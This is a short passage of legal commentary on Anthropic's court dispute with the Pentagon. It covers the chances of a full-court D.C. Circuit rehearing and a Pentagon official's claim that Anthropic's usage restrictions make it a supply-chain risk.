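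Full-court rehearings are rare, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse considers one likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to step in, but they are a small sample for judging how often it does. The dissent and the conflict with Judge Lin over retaliation are probably better reasons to expect a rehearing. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

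The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying this was because the company's terms of service rule out things the Pentagon needs, such as battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go well beyond the two that Judge Lin's order identifies as the cause of the breakdown. Michael did not mention backdoors or sabotage in the quoted remarks. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, his reason would justify buying from another supplier but would no longer support an exclusion under § 4713.
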